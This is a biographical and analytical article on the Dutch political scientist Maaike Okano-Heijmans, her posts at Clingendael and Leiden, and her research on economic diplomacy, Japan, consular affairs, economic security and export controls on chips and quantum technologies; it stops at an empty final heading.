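# Maaike Okano-Heijmans: career and work on economic diplomacy, Asia and technology

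## Education, posts and affiliations

Maaike Okano-Heijmans is a Dutch political scientist who studies how technology and digitalisation affect relations between Europe and Asia, especially China, Japan and the wider Indo-Pacific. She is a senior research fellow at the Clingendael Institute in The Hague, where she leads the programme on the Geopolitics of Technology and Digitalisation, and she teaches diplomacy at Leiden University. She first specialised in Japan and economic diplomacy (a government's use of economic means for political ends, or vice versa), and later began working on semiconductors and artificial intelligence. Clingendael and Leiden University list her in 2026 as Maaike Heijmans.

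Nearly every date and post in her biography comes from the profile on the website of her employer, Clingendael. Conference organisers and other think tanks have also published profiles of her, but these often share its wording and so add little independent confirmation.

### Clingendael and its commissioned research

Clingendael, the Netherlands Institute of International Relations, is both a think tank and a diplomatic academy. It dates its foundation to 1983, when five smaller institutes merged. Its researchers write analyses and policy recommendations, and its trainers teach diplomats, soldiers, officials and mediators. According to its annual report for 2025, *Towards a More Resilient Europe in an Uncertain World* (2026), the institute had 116 employees and more than 70 researchers. The academy gave about 250 trainings that year to about 3,500 people from 120 countries.

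Clingendael is a not-for-profit foundation, but it has to earn most of its money. In 2025 it carried out more than 600 projects and took in about €21 million. It also receives a grant from the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and it ended the year with a loss of €286,000, partly because of cuts to that grant.

Clients who commission research from Clingendael pay for it and have a large say in which questions get studied. Clingendael's *Commissioned research* lists ministries, companies, business associations and nonprofit organisations as clients, and the work ranges from short trend analyses to scenario-building and long reports. The institute makes some findings public and shares others only in closed sessions under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. It turns down commissions for lobbying or advocacy, and its executive board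 makes the final decision on each assignment. Clingendael publishes its client list every year, and its *Transparency* explains that the list groups clients by the size of their contribution. Transparify, which rates think tanks on financial openness, has given the institute five stars out of five.

In 2024, Clingendael published a policy brief that Okano-Heijmans co-wrote for the Ministry of Foreign Affairs about Dutch companies under pressure from geopolitics, sustainability and digitalisation at once. According to the brief, export controls (rules that require a government licence before certain goods, software or knowledge may go abroad) seem mainly to affect technology firms. It added that far more businesses have to cope with unfair Chinese competition, new American industrial policies and stricter European rules on matters such as corporate due diligence. It called for a trusted space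 where government and business could talk, as a basis for better innovation policy, trade promotion and financing instruments.

Much of her work falls under PROGRESS, a research framework that the Dutch ministries of Foreign Affairs and Defence finance jointly. The ministries sign agreements for several years and request research as issues come up, rather than tendering each study separately. In one round, Clingendael signed four four-year agreements, covering geopolitics and governance, Europe, security and defence, and strategic foresight. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), another Dutch think tank, shares the work, and foreign institutes such as Chatham House in London and SIPRI in Stockholm have taken part. By 2026 the framework had five work packages. Clingendael's *Progress* lists Okano-Heijmans as the contact for the first, Geopolitics and Global Governance.

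In its standard disclaimer, Clingendael holds the authors solely responsible for contents and opinions, and adds that the ministries do not endorse them. In the acknowledgements of one PROGRESS report, the Clingendael researchers state that they worked independently, but they also thank an official from each ministry for guidance throughout the research period and ministry staff for a workshop in December 2020. The ministries therefore raise the questions and can comment during the research, which is relevant when reading Okano-Heijmans's recommendations, since many of them concern what the Dutch government or the European Union should do.

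### From Amsterdam and Tokyo to The Hague

Okano-Heijmans earned master's degrees in political science from the University of Amsterdam in 2001 and in international relations from Waseda University in Tokyo in 2003. She also studied Japanese at Leiden. Scholarships paid for stays in the United States (Fulbright), Hong Kong (the Dutch Nuffic and VSB scholarships) and Japan (Monbusho, the country's education ministry). She worked at the Japanese embassy in The Hague before joining the Clingendael Institute in 2006. Clingendael gives no years for that job or for her stays in the United States and Hong Kong.

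While working there, she wrote a thesis on economic diplomacy, with a special focus on Japan, for which the University of Antwerp awarded her a doctorate in 2012. From 2008 to 2013 she was also a non-resident visiting fellow at the Australian National University's Asia-Pacific College of Diplomacy in Canberra. In 2013 she received a research fellowship from the Canon Foundation, which supports exchanges of researchers between Europe and Japan.

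Clingendael probably prepared its technology programme in the second half of 2022 and started it at the beginning of 2023. The institute's online list of research programmes dates the programme's page to 24 August 2022, but Clingendael's *Research experts*, a review of that same year, still described it as a new programme planned for launch in 2023. Clingendael's *South Korea and the Netherlands* (2023) describes a roundtable with South Korea's foreign minister, Park Jin, on 17 February 2023, at which Okano-Heijmans appeared as the programme's lead. She therefore held the title before it became part of a management layer in 2025, when Clingendael appointed about a dozen programme leads to coordinate research within its three main units.

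The defensive part of Clingendael's programme *Geopolitics of technology and digitalisation* covers cyber security, trusted supply chains and critical technologies. Its international part covers technical standards, digital projects in developing countries and Global Gateway, the European Union's programme for investing in infrastructure and digital projects abroad. The programme also includes data governance, digital trade and digital identity. Okano-Heijmans leads its team, which draws on two research units and the institute's academy. In 2025 the team surveyed Dutch companies on economic security, which means protecting an economy from coercion, harmful dependence and the loss of sensitive technology. She also joined a roundtable with King Willem-Alexander on cloud sovereignty, the question of who controls the remote computers on which a country's data and services run.

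### Teaching, networks and unofficial diplomacy

Since 2012 Okano-Heijmans has taught the course Non-Western Diplomacy in Leiden University's master's programme in International Relations and Diplomacy. The university lists her as a guest lecturer at its Institute of Security and Global Affairs. The teaching is tied to her main job at Clingendael, which counts its contribution to the degree among its multi-year commitments.

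The Asia-Pacific Research and Advice Network advised the European Commission and the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, on Asia. According to Clingendael, Okano-Heijmans was the network's scientific coordinator at the institute from 2016 until the project closed in July 2020. She coordinated only Clingendael's share of the work. The post gave her regular contact with EU officials in Brussels, in addition to the contact she already had with the ministries in The Hague.

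She also sits on the board of the European Japan Advanced Research Network, which links European scholars of Japan, and is a member of CSCAP-EU, the European branch of the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia-Pacific. Clingendael calls the council a track-two organisation. Track-one diplomacy consists of official talks between governments. In track-two dialogues, academics and other experts discuss the same problems without speaking for their governments, and any officials attend in a private capacity. Track 1.5 dialogues bring serving officials together with outside experts, usually off the record, and the officials can try out ideas without committing their governments.

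Her programme co-hosts or joins many of these mixed meetings. For 2025, Clingendael reported track 1.5 dialogues with partners from the United States, Japan, South Korea, India, the United Kingdom, Germany, France and Denmark. Research institutes also hold exchanges with each other. In February 2024, for example, Okano-Heijmans and Clingendael's director, Monika Sie Dhian Ho, presented findings on economic security in Europe at a roundtable in Tokyo. They also discussed a survey of more than 100 companies by the Institute of Geoeconomics, a Japanese think tank (Clingendael, 2024). The effect of such meetings on policy is hard to establish from outside, because most leave no public record. Her 2022 appearance before the foreign affairs committee of the Dutch House of Representatives is better documented. It took place at a roundtable on India, for which Clingendael supplied a position paper.

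She is on the editorial boards of *The Hague Journal of Diplomacy*, the *International Journal of Diplomacy and Economy* and the *Clingendael Spectator*, the institute's magazine.

### Consular affairs

Okano-Heijmans's first publications at Clingendael dealt with consular affairs, or what a state does and owes when its citizens get into trouble abroad, and had little to do with Asia. In June 2006, Heijmans and Melissen (2006) noted in *The Rising Challenge of Consular Affairs* that foreign ministries had begun to look closely at this work, while scholars still largely ignored it. Consular posts had long been known as the "Cinderella Service" and were a poor start for an ambitious diplomat. The Dutch foreign ministry was among those interested, and it commissioned a 129-page report from the same pair, *Consulaire zaken en diplomatie* (Melissen and Heijmans, 2006), subtitled "foreign affairs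 with domestic priorities".

Okano-Heijmans's main contribution to the field is the idea of "consular diplomacy". In a paper from her years as a visiting fellow in Canberra, she used the term for two developments. The first is negotiation between states over the legal framework for consular help. The second is the individual case, such as a citizen in a foreign prison, that attracts so much attention from the media, the public and politicians that it becomes a diplomatic matter. The first is familiar treaty-making and the second is rather different, but consular officers cannot handle either alone.

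She concluded that diplomats of every rank need to be ready to deal with the press and the public. Because demand for help is growing while budgets shrink, she argued, foreign ministries need a strategy for cases in which one citizen's narrow interest conflicts with the national interest. She also suggested that officials, politicians and the public rethink how much responsibility belongs to the state and how much to the traveller. That suggestion is contentious because newspapers will criticise a minister who tells a family that their relative should have been more careful, and the publicity that makes a strategy necessary also makes it hard to follow.

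Later research on consular services adopted the term, and she continued to write on the subject. Her chapter on consular diplomacy appeared in *Consular Affairs and Diplomacy*, which Clingendael lists with an introduction by Jan Melissen, her co-author in 2006. *Consular affairs* (Okano-Heijmans, 2013) covered the field for *The Oxford Handbook of Modern Diplomacy*. In 2018 she and Melissen introduced a set of articles on diplomacy and the duty of care, which Leiden University includes in a reading list. *Providing consular services to low-skilled migrant workers* (Okano-Heijmans and Price, 2020) moved from travellers to people in poorly protected jobs abroad, where consular help has to deal with human trafficking and labour exploitation.

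### How her stated interests changed

Profiles from different years show when technology became prominent in her work. Few are dated, but their contents help to place them. The Clingendael Spectator profile gives her the title of doctor and omits the Asia-Pacific Research and Advice Network, which points to the years between 2012 and 2016. Two others, from the Stockholm think tank ISDP and the Balkans Black Sea Forum, a conference, describe her as active in that network, so they date from 2016–2020. The French think tank Institut Montaigne also describes her as still working for the network, alongside her articles from December 2019 and February 2022. The Belgrade Security Forum wrote or copied its profile after the network closed in July 2020.

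| Profile | Probable date | Interests |
|---|---|---|
| Clingendael Spectator | 2012–2016 | Economic diplomacy; international relations in East Asia, especially Japan and China |
| ISDP | 2016–2020 | The same |
| Balkans Black Sea Forum | 2016–2020 | The same, plus EU-Asia relations and consular affairs |
| Institut Montaigne | Around 2020 | Connectivity, economic diplomacy and international relations between the EU and Asia |
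| Belgrade Security Forum | After July 2020 | The same, with recent projects on digital connectivity, big tech companies and the "fourth industrial revolution" |
| Clingendael | 2026 | Geopolitics of technology and digitalisation in EU-Asia relations, with a focus on China, Japan and the Indo-Pacific |

Connectivity, meaning the transport, energy, digital and human links between countries as an object of foreign policy, links her earlier interest in economic diplomacy to her later one in technology. It enters the list of her interests at the top around 2020 and soon becomes "digital connectivity". By 2026 the whole description concerns technology, and economic diplomacy appears on the page only in the title of her thesis. Her regional focus has shifted from East Asia as a field of its own to Europe's dealings with Asia, and her projects now include work on India. Both the early and late profiles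 end their account of her research with what it means for the EU, and for the Netherlands in particular.

Okano-Heijmans was writing about technology before it appeared among her listed interests. Her December 2019 article on the Institut Montaigne site covers the trade and technology conflict between the United States and China, with Japan as its case. She came to the subject through Japan, which she had studied from the start.

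## Economic diplomacy and the doctoral study of Japan

Okano-Heijmans set out her concept of economic diplomacy in a journal article and then applied it to Japan in her doctoral thesis, which Brill published as a book in 2013. The book's first chapter has nearly the same title and section headings as the article.

She began with the confusion over what "economic diplomacy" means. In November 2009 the Dutch foreign minister, Maxime Verhagen, wrote to parliament that economic diplomacy added €100–200 million a year to Dutch prosperity. Okano-Heijmans (2011) pointed out in *Conceptualizing Economic Diplomacy* that the study behind that figure covered only trade missions that included a cabinet member. Such missions are one tool among many, so their returns are little guide to those of the rest.

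### Definition and types

Okano-Heijmans defines economic diplomacy as both "the use of political means as leverage in international negotiations" for the sake of national prosperity and "the use of economic leverage to increase the political stability of the ...". An example of the first is a minister lobbying a foreign government on behalf of a company, and an example of the second is a government suspending aid to put political pressure on another. Chinese scholars use their own term, *jingji waijiao*, in the same two senses, according to The Asan Forum's *Chinese Perspectives on Economic Diplomacy*.

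In this account the state is the main actor, though companies and interest groups influence what it does. Okano-Heijmans places the tools of economic diplomacy on a scale. At the "business end", governments and companies work together for commercial gain and weigh costs and benefits in economic terms. At the "power-play end", governments pursue strategic goals and weigh costs and benefits in political terms. The table lists the five strands she distinguishes, roughly from the business end to the power-play end.

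| Strand | Examples of tools |
|---|---|
| Commercial diplomacy | Promotion of trade, investment and tourism; lobbying for companies |
| Trade diplomacy | Free trade agreements; talks at the World Trade Organization (WTO); tariffs; import and export licences |
| Financial diplomacy | Currency swaps; exchange-rate policy; purchase or sale of government bonds |
| Inducements | Grants and loans; debt relief; access to technology |
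| Sanctions | Embargoes; boycotts; suspension of aid; blacklists |

Export licences and access to technology were minor entries in 2011. They later became central to her work on chips.

The strands overlap, and their place on the scale depends on the country. Western governments mostly give development aid for political purposes, such as good governance and human rights. Asian governments use it more to strengthen the donor's and the recipient's economies through trade and investment, and Japan, China and India prefer to call it economic cooperation. The pattern is reversed for trade agreements, which European governments tend to use for commercial aims, while Asian governments also use them to compete for regional influence. She therefore says the scale describes Western practice and needs adjusting for Asia and the Middle East.

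A second framework sets out four things a researcher should examine in each case: the context, the tools, the "theatres" (the institutions and forums where governments negotiate) and the process of negotiation. Scholars of international relations mostly study the context, economists the tools, political economists the theatres and students of diplomacy the process. She argued that these groups rarely learn from one another, and that a government needs all four views to choose well.

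### Commercial diplomacy, trade policy and economic statecraft

Okano-Heijmans uses "economic diplomacy" as the umbrella term. Commercial diplomacy is the part that promotes a country's businesses abroad, for example when a minister takes company directors on a trade mission.

Trade policy concerns the terms on which goods and services cross borders. Trade diplomacy is the negotiation of those terms with other governments, as in a WTO deal on tariff cuts. A political economist might ask how the WTO works within the world trading system, whereas a student of economic diplomacy would ask why and how a government negotiated the deal. The motive can be strategic. In 2003 the US trade representative, Robert Zoellick, said that Washington looked for cooperation on foreign policy and security when it chose partners for free trade agreements.

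Economic statecraft is closer to the power-play end. The political scientist David Baldwin, whose 1985 book made the term standard, defined it as a government's attempts to influence others with resources that have a market price. Most studies of statecraft deal with coercion by a single state. One of the oldest examples of such coercion is Athens's trade boycott of Megara, an ally of Sparta. The concept of economic diplomacy also covers rewards, ordinary bargaining and the domestic pressures on governments.

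### The argument about Japan

In *Economic Diplomacy*, Okano-Heijmans (2013) starts from the premise that economic and political interests reinforce each other, so a government should consider them together. She contrasts this with the usual approach in the United States and Europe, which puts more weight on the link between military and economic power. The premise has exceptions. As she notes in her 2011 article, an embargo may serve a political aim, but it also closes a market to the country's own exporters. The premise works better as advice on how to organise foreign policy than as a general law.

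Japan formally renounced military force for offensive purposes after the Second World War, which in Okano-Heijmans's view partly explains why it relied so heavily on economic tools. According to the publisher's description of the book, she presents Japan as having used economic diplomacy for national security more than any other nation.

Japan also relied on the United States for its security. In *Japan's Security Renaissance*, Pyle (2017) describes a country that defined itself as a trading state and paid billions of dollars a year towards the cost of American protection. In Pyle's view, this left Japan badly prepared for the world after the Cold War, without its own intelligence gathering or strategic planning. Economic diplomacy may have contributed to Japan's safety, but the Japanese record cannot show that it would have been enough without American forces.

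The last step concerns change. Okano-Heijmans expects governments to turn to economic diplomacy when globalisation speeds up and agreed rules are lacking, and when power is shifting between states. From the 1990s both conditions applied to Japan, whose economy stagnated while China's grew. *Japan's New Economic Diplomacy* (2012), an article with the same title as the book's fifth chapter, follows the response through the five strands:

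- In commercial diplomacy, the government added tourism promotion and turned its support for trade and investment towards energy and the environment.
- Trade negotiations, which domestic politics had long held up, gained new momentum in 2010.
- Financial diplomacy looked promising in the early 2000s and then stalled.
- Development cooperation also shifted towards energy and the environment.
- Sanctions ceased to be taboo, especially against North Korea.

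Japan had added more power play to a policy that had been mainly commercial. Okano-Heijmans still judged this a change of tactics rather than strategy, because neither the government nor business much wanted to follow Western practice.

In *Japanese Economic Policy toward Asia*, Yoshimatsu (2013) instead argues that international shifts provide only the background, while domestic politics determines how far and in what form policy changes. Yoshimatsu stresses the ruling party's interests and the channels through which business takes part in policymaking. Okano-Heijmans's finding on trade negotiations fits this account rather well, because China's rise can explain why Japan wanted new agreements but not why they had to wait until 2010.

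### What one country can show

Japan suits the concept because it used economic tools so widely and for so long. The book takes one case from each end of the scale, with a chapter on the promotion of environmental and energy technology and another on relations with North Korea, including the normalisation talks that began in 1991. Because both cases involve the same state, with the same constitution and many of the same institutions, differences between them are more likely to come from the aims and the partner than from national habits. Japan is also a fairly demanding test, since Okano-Heijmans drew the scale with Western countries in mind.

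A study of Japan alone cannot establish that Japan relied on economic diplomacy more than any other nation. It also cannot show whether the approach would suit a state with large armed forces, or one without a powerful protector. The book offers its lessons to both Western and East Asian governments, and Okano-Heijmans later applied the idea to the EU, a very different actor. *Who is afraid of European economic diplomacy?* (Okano-Heijmans and Montesano, 2016) called for a coordinated approach in the EU, which had stepped up its activities from 2013 and become more strategic in 2015.

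### Green technology as a worked case

*Japan's 'Green' Economic Diplomacy* (2012), published in *The Pacific Review*, examines how Japan used environmental and energy technology in its foreign relations. It covers the railway, nuclear power, water and next-generation car industries.

The policy began within Japan, where officials and companies had long treated environmental protection as an opportunity for industry, and the government supported innovation in selected fields. From the late 1980s, the government also used the resulting technology in its diplomacy. By the time of the article, public-private partnerships were growing stronger, and individual politicians and semi-governmental institutions had taken on new roles.

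Two public bodies help deliver the money and expertise to other countries. The Diplomat (2019) reported that the Japan Bank for International Cooperation had invested hundreds of billions of yen since 2010 in projects that save energy or cut greenhouse gas emissions. The Japan International Cooperation Agency, which handles development aid, funds and advises on renewable energy, water conservation and disaster reduction.

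Japan had three main aims: new markets, secure supplies of resources and cooperative relations with other countries. Climate change, domestic politics and the shifting balance of power also played a part. These concerns fit Japan's tradition of "comprehensive security", which counts economic and resource risks as threats alongside military ones. Military security in the narrow sense was hardly a factor.

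The policy belongs at the business end of her scale because finding customers was a leading aim, but it uses several strands at once. Lobbying for a railway company is commercial diplomacy, while a cheap loan to the buyer is an inducement. It also illustrates what she means by interests that reinforce each other, since one project can bring a Japanese firm an order and improve relations with the country that places it.

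It is harder to say whether the policy succeeded. Okano-Heijmans had warned in 2011 that most economic diplomacy has several motives, often unstated, and that immediate results may differ from long-term ones. Export orders are fairly easy to count, but crediting them to diplomacy would require knowing what the companies would have sold without it.

### "Cold politics, hot economics"

Japan's relations with China are a harder test of the idea that economic and political interests reinforce each other. In the early 2000s people often summed them up as "cold politics, hot economics", because the two governments quarrelled while trade and investment flourished. Japan had a principle of keeping politics and economics separate, *seikei bunri*. According to *Japan's "Pragmatic" Diplomacy Towards the PRC*, Japan consistently defended this principle after China's reforms of 1978 to keep relations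 stable through business.

The quarrel grew worse after 2001, when Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi committed himself to annual visits to the Yasukuni Shrine, which honours Japan's war dead, among them convicted war criminals. Okano-Heijmans (2007), in *Japan's Economic Diplomacy towards China*, asked what was true in the slogan. She looked at collective memory, or how a society remembers its past, and traced its effects at three levels:

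- At the multilateral level, rivalry with China in Japan's regional diplomacy could inflame disputes about history and damage economic relations that were otherwise good.
- At the bilateral level, summit meetings stalled under Koizumi and economic negotiations slowed down.
- At the domestic level, politicians' personal choices, public opinion and a few small but powerful lobby groups could make disputes over history worse.

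The slowdown in negotiations is the strongest evidence against the slogan. The slogan described business fairly well, since companies could keep trading and investing while ministers refused to meet, but it was a poor description of economic diplomacy, which depends on governments talking to each other. Okano-Heijmans concluded that the people conducting Japan's economic diplomacy were either not aware enough of these processes or unable to shape them.

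The effect of memory is difficult to isolate because China and Japan had other reasons to quarrel. Clingendael's *China and Japan* (2007) lists Taiwan, missile defence and oil and gas drilling rights among the tensions that preceded the violent anti-Japanese demonstrations of April 2005. Some of these disputes would probably have strained negotiations even without the shrine visits. But Koizumi's successor, Shinzo Abe, soon arranged the first full summit in five years, which suggests that a leader's choices also mattered.

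Later events cast more doubt on the slogan. The Lowy Institute's *Japan-China* (2013) noted that Beijing had shown it was willing to politicise the economic relationship, and that Japanese companies were worried. Political and economic interests were still closely linked, but each could harm the other.

### A more competitive Japan

Five years after the book, Okano-Heijmans and Asano (2018) found in *Economic Diplomacy in Japanese Foreign Policy* that Japan increasingly saw economic diplomacy as zero-sum, treating another country's gain as its own loss. They also found a limited degree of "securitisation", the treatment of economic matters as questions of security. Japan was promoting sales of military and aerospace technology, and its development aid to Southeast Asia now included patrol vessels.

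This was a marked change from the green diplomacy of 2012, in which military security had barely figured. It also departed from the older restraints Pyle lists, including bans on exporting arms and sharing defence technology. Patrol vessels are hard to place on the 2011 scale because a government gives them as aid, but the recipient uses them to police its waters. The earlier verdict that only Japan's tactics had changed therefore looks less secure.

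Other aims in the chapter were economic: reform at home, especially in agriculture, and new rules and standards for international business. Okano-Heijmans and Asano added that China and other neighbours regularly looked to Japanese practice, past and present, when making their own policies. They thought this should make Japanese policymakers both proud and somewhat concerned. Brookings' *China, Japan, and the Art of Economic Statecraft* (2020) describes a widespread view that China had by then outdone Japan even in economic engagement, the "jewel" of Japanese diplomacy.

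According to the 2018 chapter, the zero-sum trend was likely to last at least as long as Abe was prime minister. It continued after he left office in 2020. In *Economic Security in Japan*, Armstrong (2024) discusses a country still preoccupied with disrupted supply chains and the use of trade as a weapon.

### Reception and objections

Scholarly reviews of the book are hard to find, but other researchers have cited Okano-Heijmans's articles. The academic networking site ResearchGate at one point counted 43 citations of the 2011 article, and the database Scopus has counted 24 of her article on green technology. These numbers are respectable but modest, and they do not show whether the researchers agreed with her. The main objections come from neighbouring fields and from points she raised herself.

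Many economists regard economic diplomacy as interference in the market. They argue that companies can find customers without the state, and that official support favours the powerful and encourages corruption. Okano-Heijmans replied that intervention can sometimes bring economic benefits even by the economists' own standards, and that governments have political and security interests which a cost-benefit analysis leaves out. She also noted that even the most liberal governments intervened during the financial crises of the late 1990s and 2008. Such interventions make it unrealistic to expect economic diplomacy to disappear, but they do not show that a particular trade mission or subsidy is worth the money.

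Okano-Heijmans's concept of economic diplomacy is broad, but it excludes military force and diplomacy that uses political means for purely political ends, such as mediation in a border dispute. She also leaves out bargaining among domestic groups as a subject in its own right, although she considers it important for understanding what governments do.

The boundary is much less clear within economic policy. When two governments exchange tariff cuts, they use an economic tool for an economic goal. The definition covers this only if the negotiation counts as the political means. Her list of tools also includes exchange-rate policy and import quotas, which a government can set without negotiating. The two goals, prosperity and stability, cover most of what any government wants.

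Her list of types has also varied. According to Clingendael's summary of her later chapter for the *SAGE Handbook of Diplomacy*, she called economic diplomacy a contested concept and named "at least three" types: commercial diplomacy, trade diplomacy and development cooperation. Sanctions and financial diplomacy are not among them.

Okano-Heijmans asked readers to judge the 2011 framework by whether it brought order to scattered practices and gave researchers hypotheses to test. The individual strands serve those purposes better than the umbrella term "economic diplomacy". Anyone can check whether Japan has become readier to impose sanctions, but it is hard to imagine evidence that it does not practise economic diplomacy.

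## Connectivity, economic security and export controls on chips

In her work on connectivity, Okano-Heijmans applied her ideas about economic diplomacy to infrastructure. A government that finances data cables in another country can win orders for its own companies and gain political influence there, much as Japan hoped to do with its railway technology. But a country can also become dependent on whoever builds its networks, and that concern led her to work on economic security and then on chips.

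### The Digital Silk Road and Global Gateway

China launched the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of infrastructure investment abroad, in 2013. Its digital part is known as the Digital Silk Road. In *Strengthening digital economic security in Europe*, Okano-Heijmans, Gomes and Kono (2023) attributed the Digital Silk Road to China's wish to spread its technology and technical standards, since foreign networks that work smoothly with Chinese ones extend Chinese influence. They also thought the EU could copy part of this approach, arguing that it would need to deliver large-scale digital projects to gain credibility in developing countries.

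Okano-Heijmans wrote about Global Gateway, the EU's own programme, for Institut Montaigne in February 2022. Its digital side has stayed small. In *Connecting the Dots*, Gomes and Okano-Heijmans counted six digital infrastructure projects among the 46 flagship projects for 2025. They proposed a matching method that recurs in Clingendael's briefs of 2023–2025. The researchers list the fields in which the Netherlands is strong, such as health technology, educational technology, semiconductors and logistics, then look for partner countries that need this expertise and for gaps in what other Europeans offer.

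The results differed by country. Indonesia wants cheap solutions, which European suppliers cannot always provide. South Africa clearly prefers Chinese offers. India was the most promising of the three because it is trying to reduce its digital dependence on China. A good match between sectors is therefore not enough if the price is too high or the partner is content with its current supplier. Okano-Heijmans wrote about India again with Jelle van den Wijngaard in a book chapter that PubAffairs Bruxelles summarised. They argued for technology cooperation between Japan, India and the EU, partly because relations with the United States had become less certain.

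### Economic security, national security and open strategic autonomy

The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs uses "economic security" to mean that the country's economy and companies can withstand the risks of cross-border business and geopolitical change. In export controls, national security has traditionally meant keeping weapons and militarily useful goods away from potential enemies. Open strategic autonomy is a broader political aim of the EU, which wants to be able to act on its own choices while staying open to trade.

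A government that refuses to license the export of a machine that a foreign army might use is acting to protect national security. Helping companies find a second supplier of a critical mineral serves economic security, and also open strategic autonomy if the government does it without closing its market.

EU officials spoke widely of "open strategic autonomy" from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. In June 2023 the European Commission switched to "economic security" with a new strategy of that name. Writing for the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, Okano-Heijmans and colleagues advised the government to do the same and stop arguing over terminology. They attributed the shift to the contest between the United States and China from 2018, the pandemic, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In an opinion article, Okano-Heijmans and Gomes called the strategy a milestone but objected that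 it focused too much on risks, and they called for more outreach to companies and emerging economies.

The 2023 report sorts policies into four categories. "Promote" covers support for industry, "Shape" covers influence on standards and projects abroad, "Regulate" covers rules, and "Protect" covers defensive measures such as export controls. According to the report, European governments had adopted protective measures quickly but lagged on promoting and shaping. Clingendael's *Exploring Economic Security Toolkits* (2025) compares eleven countries along similar lines. The examples it recommends include Finland's close work with businesses and Japan's Economic Security Council.

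Economic security is still loosely defined. In a 2025 paper on technology, Okano-Heijmans and two colleagues defined it as the EU's ability to make decisions and assert itself in the digital domain, which is close to strategic autonomy. *Instruments of economic security*, from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, concentrates on economic coercion and notes that some of the EU's new instruments go beyond that. The wider definition makes it easier to bring ministries together, but also to present ordinary protection of industry as security. Okano-Heijmans, van der Laan and Houtkamp (2025) acknowledge in *How Dutch companies deal with economic security* that many developing economies already see such policies as protectionist.

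Their survey, which the same ministry requested, suggests that many companies do not know the term either. Ninety Dutch companies in sensitive or vital sectors took part, and 67 finished the questionnaire. Only 54% of those that answered knew the term, compared with 99% in a Japanese survey of 100 firms. But after reading the ministry's definition, 87% saw risks for their own business. The comparison with Japan needs some care because a fifth of the Dutch participants had ten employees or fewer. Among large Dutch companies, 70% knew the term. The researchers also could not establish how well the sample represented Dutch high-tech business.

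### Choke points and indispensability

A choke point is a step in a supply chain that few suppliers control and that is hard to replace. HCSS cites the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who describe how states can exploit such positions by using their authority over a central node in a network to cut off an adversary, or threaten to.

*Beyond Lego* (Gomes, Okano-Heijmans and van den Wijngaard, 2025) looked for choke points that Europe might control. It used an AI chatbot as an example to explain the "technology stack", the layers on which a digital product rests, from raw materials and hard infrastructure to data, algorithms and applications. Europe depends on other countries in many of these layers, and replacing everything they supply would be hugely expensive. The paper therefore advised the EU to concentrate its money where it already competes, especially where it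 could control a choke point.

The goal is indispensability, which means that others depend on you so much that coercing you would hurt them. The Jacques Delors Institute's *Comparing Economic Security Strategies* (2025) describes "strategic indispensability" as a Japanese concept and recommends it to the EU. Japan was the first country Okano-Heijmans studied, and she had again taken up an idea with roots there.

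### ASML and the controls of 2023

By December 2019, when Institut Montaigne published her article on Japan's position between Washington and Beijing, Okano-Heijmans was writing about the contest over technology. The Netherlands faced a similar problem because of ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on chips. ASML has a monopoly on the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that chipmakers need for the most advanced chips. The Japanese companies Canon and Nikon compete with it in the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) technology, according to Clingendael's *How AI Chips Became a Tool of Global Power* (2025).

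In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and pressed the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. According to *The power of control*, a 2023 paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, the three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 without a press conference or joint statement. The Netherlands and Japan announced their own controls in the following months, and the Dutch rules took effect in September. They do not name a target country but broadly match the American measures against China.

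In February 2023, between the deal and the Dutch announcement, Gomes and Okano-Heijmans published a chapter on Japan in the Leiden Asia Centre's *Dutch semi-conductor interests in Asia*. It follows Japan's chip industry from its beginnings in the 1960s through world leadership and decline to its recent recovery. Government policy mattered at every stage, and concessions to the United States contributed to the decline. Gomes and Okano-Heijmans thought Europe could learn from Japan's clarity about its strategic objectives, which helped companies and officials act together.

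Whether the controls work is disputed. Clingendael's article on AI chips mentions claims that the Chinese company SMIC has made 5-nanometre circuits, which would undermine the assumption that such chips require the latest Western machines.

### The 2024 report on quantum technologies

After chips, governments began to discuss export controls on artificial intelligence, biotechnology and quantum technologies, which use the behaviour of very small particles for computing, communication and measurement. *Balancing openness, economic security and national security* (Okano-Heijmans, Gomes and Dekker, 2024) examined how Europe could prepare for these controls instead of reacting to American ones. Quantum Delta NL, which promotes the Dutch quantum sector, funded the study. The authors take sole responsibility for the content, but the report warns against early controls, which would hurt the sector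 that Quantum Delta NL promotes.

The authors interviewed experts on export controls and quantum technology and held two workshops, in November and December 2023. They assumed that competition with China would continue and built four scenarios for 2030 from two uncertainties: how far EU countries would cooperate with each other, and how far the United States would cooperate with them.

| | The United States acts alone | The United States cooperates |
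|---|---|---|
| **EU countries act separately** | Washington puts pressure on single states, and the Netherlands has little bargaining power | Washington treats each state as an equal, but a deal that suits the Dutch may harm industries elsewhere in the EU |
| **EU countries coordinate** | Governments keep their licensing powers but respond to Washington together | The two sides give equal weight to the effects on European and American industry |

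The experts preferred the last of these, which the paper calls an "optimal but utopian vision for many", but considered somewhat more cooperation than in 2024, both within the EU and with Washington, a more realistic goal. The American axis is not very clear, because even the "cooperative" United States in the appendix imposes controls regardless of what the EU wants. The difference is that Europeans can still align the measures with their own interests.

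### Three dilemmas

Governments used to settle most export controls in international groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, which lists conventional arms and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). The group works by consensus, and Russia's membership has deadlocked talks on new dual-use controls. Private companies also now develop much of the technology that armies later adopt, and they do so faster than governments can update the lists. The paper identifies three dilemmas for whatever comes next.

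In March 2023 the Dutch government gave three objectives for its export controls on chips: to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, to avoid long-term strategic dependence, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. It placed all three under national security, although the last two are largely economic. Okano-Heijmans and her co-authors would let international groups discuss economic security too, but separately from weapons, on which governments agree more easily.

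Universities and companies need foreign talent and international projects for their research, but governments worry that know-how will leak through them. Stricter rules reduce that risk but also make it harder to recruit good people.

The last dilemma is how to control things that nobody can inspect at a border, such as algorithms, AI models and knowledge. The Wassenaar lists mostly cover software that runs dual-use hardware. They also include "intrusion software", a category aimed at surveillance tools, but industry has found it extremely difficult to describe such software without also covering legitimate products. Much of this material is already public and has no single location. The authors call for better mechanisms but do not design any, so this is the least developed part of the report.

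### Coalitions of technology holders

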